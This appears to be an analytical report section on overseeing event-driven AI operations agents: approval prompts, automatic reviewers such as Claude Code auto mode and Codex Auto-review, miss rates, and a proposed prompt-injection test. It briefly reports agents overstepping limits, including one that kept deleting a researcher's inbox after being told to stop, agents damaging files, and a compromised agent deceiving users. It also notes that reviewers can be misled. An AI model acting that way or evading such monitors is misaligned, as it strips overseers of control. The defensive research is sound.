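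A better test would run a realistic operations agent for several weeks on ordinary tickets, build alerts and chat messages. People outside the company that made the model would attack the agent only through the public form, seeing only what a customer sees and changing their approach after each failure. They could rehearse on a copy of the agent. The organisers would publish the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with safeguards on and off. They would also count how many honest requests the agent refused, because an agent that ignored every ticket would get a perfect security score.

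Such a test looks feasible. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) have already run a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, and their paper lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government bodies that test AI models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company also had outside evaluators, including METR, test the model before release.

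Tests should count each attacker's whole campaign as one trial, since attempts within a campaign aren't independent. If 300 independent campaigns all failed, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 similar campaigns would succeed. That would be good enough for an agent that only drafts replies, but if an agent had root access, a 1 per cent chance that each determined attacker could take over every server would still be too high.

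## Does approval still work when the approver is away?

Since a model will sometimes follow instructions written by a stranger, the company may want a person to check consequential actions. But an event-driven agent does much of its work while that person is away. Suppose a build alert arrives at three in the morning and the operations agent tries to restore the previous release while the on-call engineer is asleep. The software can hold the action until she answers, run it without her approval, or have an automatic reviewer decide.

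Some people would rather lose a few hours than let a model approve changes to live servers. Others reply that people approve almost everything, so waiting for a person to respond adds delay and very little safety.

### Three choices in Claude Code

In Claude Code's manual mode, the session waits at each permission prompt. Even if a relay sends the prompt to the engineer's phone, she has to wake up and read it. If a prompt for permission to run a script appears at midnight, it may hold up the night's tickets and any later outage alert until morning, when the facts may have changed.

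The user can instead switch off most prompts. The work then continues overnight, but nobody sees a mistake until it has happened. Anthropic recommends switching them off only in environments the user trusts, and a few actions still need approval in every mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the actions had run without a prompt. In 31 of the 105, including some of the same 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often unattended work goes well.

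The third choice, an automatic reviewer, is now the usual one. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on individual and team plans would send risky tool calls to a classifier instead of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. But if the classifier refuses three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if it is running without an interface. The engineer could therefore wake up to a session that has paused or ended.

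### How often people say yes

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, up from the 93 per cent it reported earlier. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them but only 3 per cent of individual requests, though a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

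Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

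That way of supervising an agent depends on someone being present, and it can fail even then. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. An engineer who is asleep wouldn't know to interrupt.

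*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change in people who review code written by agents. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 people, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was usually sound, but they were also inspecting it less closely.

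Fewer approval prompts could leave people more attention for each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) described a sandbox that lets Claude Code work freely within limits on files and network connections. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was arguing that safety should rest on such fixed limits rather than on prompts or the model's judgement alone.

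### Whether people notice a harmful action

Usage figures show how often people approve actions, but not whether the actions were safe, so Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

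Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. But the testers weren't working on their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own servers were at risk.

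Detection rates in other studies ranged from 2.7 to 75.8 per cent:

| Study | Participants | What they had to notice | Share noticed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside the software industry | Seven actions beyond the task, out of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Six forbidden actions out of 12 | 45.0% |
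| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 20 volunteers | Six forbidden actions out of 12 | 75.8% |
| *Are You Sure?* | 303 people | Deception by a compromised agent | 2.7% |

The results probably differ largely because of how often something was wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) made half of all requests harmful, so their volunteers soon had much more reason to be suspicious than an engineer who has approved a thousand harmless restarts. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested a harder case than a bad command, because the agent itself passed the deception on to the user.

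Hossain and colleagues also tested whether a better approval prompt helps. In one example, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built earlier from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an ordinary prompt doesn't reveal the problem. The best version quoted the user's original restriction and stated what the action would do, given the earlier steps. It reduced the unsafe approval rate to 24.2 per cent, from 55.0 per cent with an ordinary prompt.

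Most of that gain came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts in time order brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5 per cent, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. People also took longer to decide with the clearer prompt, a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16.

Yan's study, which had 113 participants after exclusions, casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. One group decided on all 18 actions in a simulated day. For a second group, a model approved eight safe actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The second group approved 46 per cent of those seven, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. Some of the seven were minor, though. Most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had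 asked it to.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Software can apply such rules at any hour, so they could protect a user who is away, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and this group blocked less overreach than either of the others. Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

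### What automatic reviewers check

A model that approves actions doesn't tire after 50 prompts, but its decisions depend on what its developers let it read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a classifier checks Claude's actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, except for file reads and edits inside the project folder. The classifier sees only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. A separate check scans those results and warns Claude about suspicious text.

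The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and it wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second reconsiders whatever the first flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both stages could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

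In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only its requests to act outside it. The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. In OpenAI's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds another way forward in four of those seven cases and asks the user in the other three, so the user is interrupted three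 times instead of 720.

When OpenAI's reviewer judged requests that users had approved, it approved 99.1 per cent of them. If the users were right, its false-alarm rate was 0.9 per cent. The published miss rates for the two reviewers vary much more:

| Reviewer | Test | Cases | Missed | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Real actions beyond the request | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
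| Anthropic | Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic and a research company |
| Anthropic | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% | Anthropic with Apollo Research |
| Anthropic | Ambiguous server-administration requests | 128 | 81% | An outside stress test |
| OpenAI | Synthetic actions beyond the request | Not given | 9.7% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injection | Not given | 0.7% | OpenAI |

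The 81 per cent comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which reports on a test that used deliberately unclear scenarios. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits, which skip the classifier. The gap between 11 and 81 per cent suggests that auto mode is good at spotting an obviously destructive command and much worse at working out what a vague request permits. The second problem matters to the small company because an engineer who writes "fix the login server" at night may not say which server or how.

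OpenAI's 0.7 per cent miss rate covers only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included others, such as destructive deletions, the rate rose to 9.8 per cent, although they considered most of the additional misses minor. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* cautions that the feature is not a deterministic guarantee and that it checks only the agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

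Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the newest models without auto mode, so most of that protection came from the models. The Codex results are better evidence that a reviewer can help, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review.

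Both companies' reviewers compare an action with what the user asked for, but when a ticket starts an event-driven agent's work, there may be no user request to compare it with. If the software presents the ticket to the reviewer as a user's message, a stranger can authorise the agent's actions by writing a ticket. If it leaves the ticket out, the reviewer may block ordinary work because nobody seems to have asked for it. A company deploying the agent could give the reviewer a standing description of what the agent may do for each kind of event, but it would then be setting limits in advance again.

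At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Most of the operations agent's work on the company's servers consists of such changes.

### Rules that work without a person present

If people miss harmful prompts and automatic reviewers misjudge vague requests, the company could set firm rules in advance. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed proposals for letting users set such rules. They started with 30 papers and systems, excluded 9 as out of scope, and compared the remaining 21, which date from 2024 to 2026. For each, they recorded how a user states a policy, how the software turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces them.

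The 21 proposals pursue three main aims. Twelve try to keep the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven express policies in a formal language that a program can check. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, either by applying fixed code without AI or by asking the user. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieves all three.

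Michael and Roesner consider two systems the closest. AC4A lets users write rules in ordinary language or choose from a list, but it doesn't define its formal basis and leaves some checks to outside tools that may use AI. Prudentia, the version of FIDES that plans around approvals, has formal labels and firm enforcement but still relies on asking the user. The conclusion may be slightly too strong, because they also cite a third system, FORGE, as an example of each of the three aims.

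When the user is away, each missing property causes a different problem. If writing the rules takes too much effort, the engineer may never do it. An informal policy may not cover a case that comes up at night, and enforcement by a model can fail when a stranger's text misleads it. Deterministic enforcement that relies on asking the user still leaves the agent waiting for an answer. Michael and Roesner add that none of the systems has a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

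They also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most relied on frequent permission prompts, and the usual alternative was to let a model make decisions that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting and offered no way to approve actions in advance. They found no way to set permissions in agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser.

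Claude's chatbot created an e-mail draft without asking, with its "Needs approval" setting switched on. Claude Cowork users could not withdraw access to a folder during a session. Codex was more open about its automatic reviewer, but users could only switch it on or off for all tools at once. The products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could only observe their behaviour, and some of it may have changed since. Nobody has yet shown that people would use a system with all three qualities to settle decisions in advance. In Yan's study, most participants chose "ask" even though the rules took little effort to write.

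### 200 prompts or five

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day that need approval, and 1 per cent of them are harmful. Over 100 days that makes 200 harmful actions. If s is the share of them that reach the approver and d is the share of those that the approver stops, then:

harmful actions that run = 200 × (1 − s × d)

Suppose the engineer performs like Anthropic's testers. She catches 17 per cent of harmful actions in her first 50 prompts of the day and 5 per cent in the other 150, an average of 8 per cent. With only five prompts, she catches 17 per cent. The result then depends on what happens to the other 195 actions:

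| Arrangement | s | d | Harmful actions that run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person sees all 200 prompts a day | 100% | 8% | 184 |
| A person sees five at random; the rest run | 2.5% | 17% | 199 |
| A person sees five, including every harmful one | 100% | 17% | 166 |
| The same five, with a summary of consequences | 100% | 76% | 48 |
| An automatic reviewer refuses what it flags | 100% | 83% | 34 |
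| The reviewer sends what it flags to a person | 83% | 17% | 172 |

Cutting the number of prompts achieves little by itself. If the company drops prompts without regard to risk, it does slightly worse than before. Even if the five remaining prompts include every harmful action, a person with Anthropic's detection rate still approves most of the harmful actions. If the reviewer's refusals go to that person, the person also approves most of the harmful actions that the reviewer had stopped. In Yan's study the loss was smaller, but people still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that the model referred to them. A sandbox can do better than any row in the table for the actions it makes impossible, because nobody has to detect them.

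These results depend on rates from very different tests. The 76 per cent comes from volunteers who saw a harmful request half the time, and it would probably be lower if only 1 request in 100 were harmful. The reviewer's 83 per cent comes from Anthropic's 52 cases, and it could fall below 20 per cent if the requests were as ambiguous as those in the outside stress test. The time saved is more certain. At 16 seconds each, 200 ordinary prompts take about 53 minutes a day, while five detailed ones at 33 seconds each take less than three minutes.

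### A field study of absent approvers

None of these experiments tested people who receive an occasional request on a phone while doing something else. A study could test this by recruiting companies that already run event-driven agents and randomly assigning their sessions to one of three arrangements. In the first, every consequential action would wait for a person to answer by phone. In the second, an automatic reviewer would decide. In the third, the reviewer would handle routine actions, and a person would receive about five detailed requests a day.

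The researchers would occasionally insert a decoy, a request for a harmful action that the gate would never carry out. Participants would agree to this beforehand without knowing when a decoy would come. Decoys would have to be rare, perhaps one per person every two weeks, so that people didn't start looking for them. Some should be obvious, such as deleting a database, and others should depend on what the user had authorised. They should arrive at night and at weekends as well as during office hours.

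The researchers would need about 250 decoys in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 15 per cent from one of 25 per cent. They would need more in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A few hundred approvers could review enough decoys within three months. People with no stake in either company's reviewer should run the study and publish its design before it starts.

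They would also record how long each legitimate action waited, how many legitimate actions the approver refused, and how many participants turned off the prompts. A company could then calculate how many extra hours of delay human approval causes for each additional harmful action it stops.
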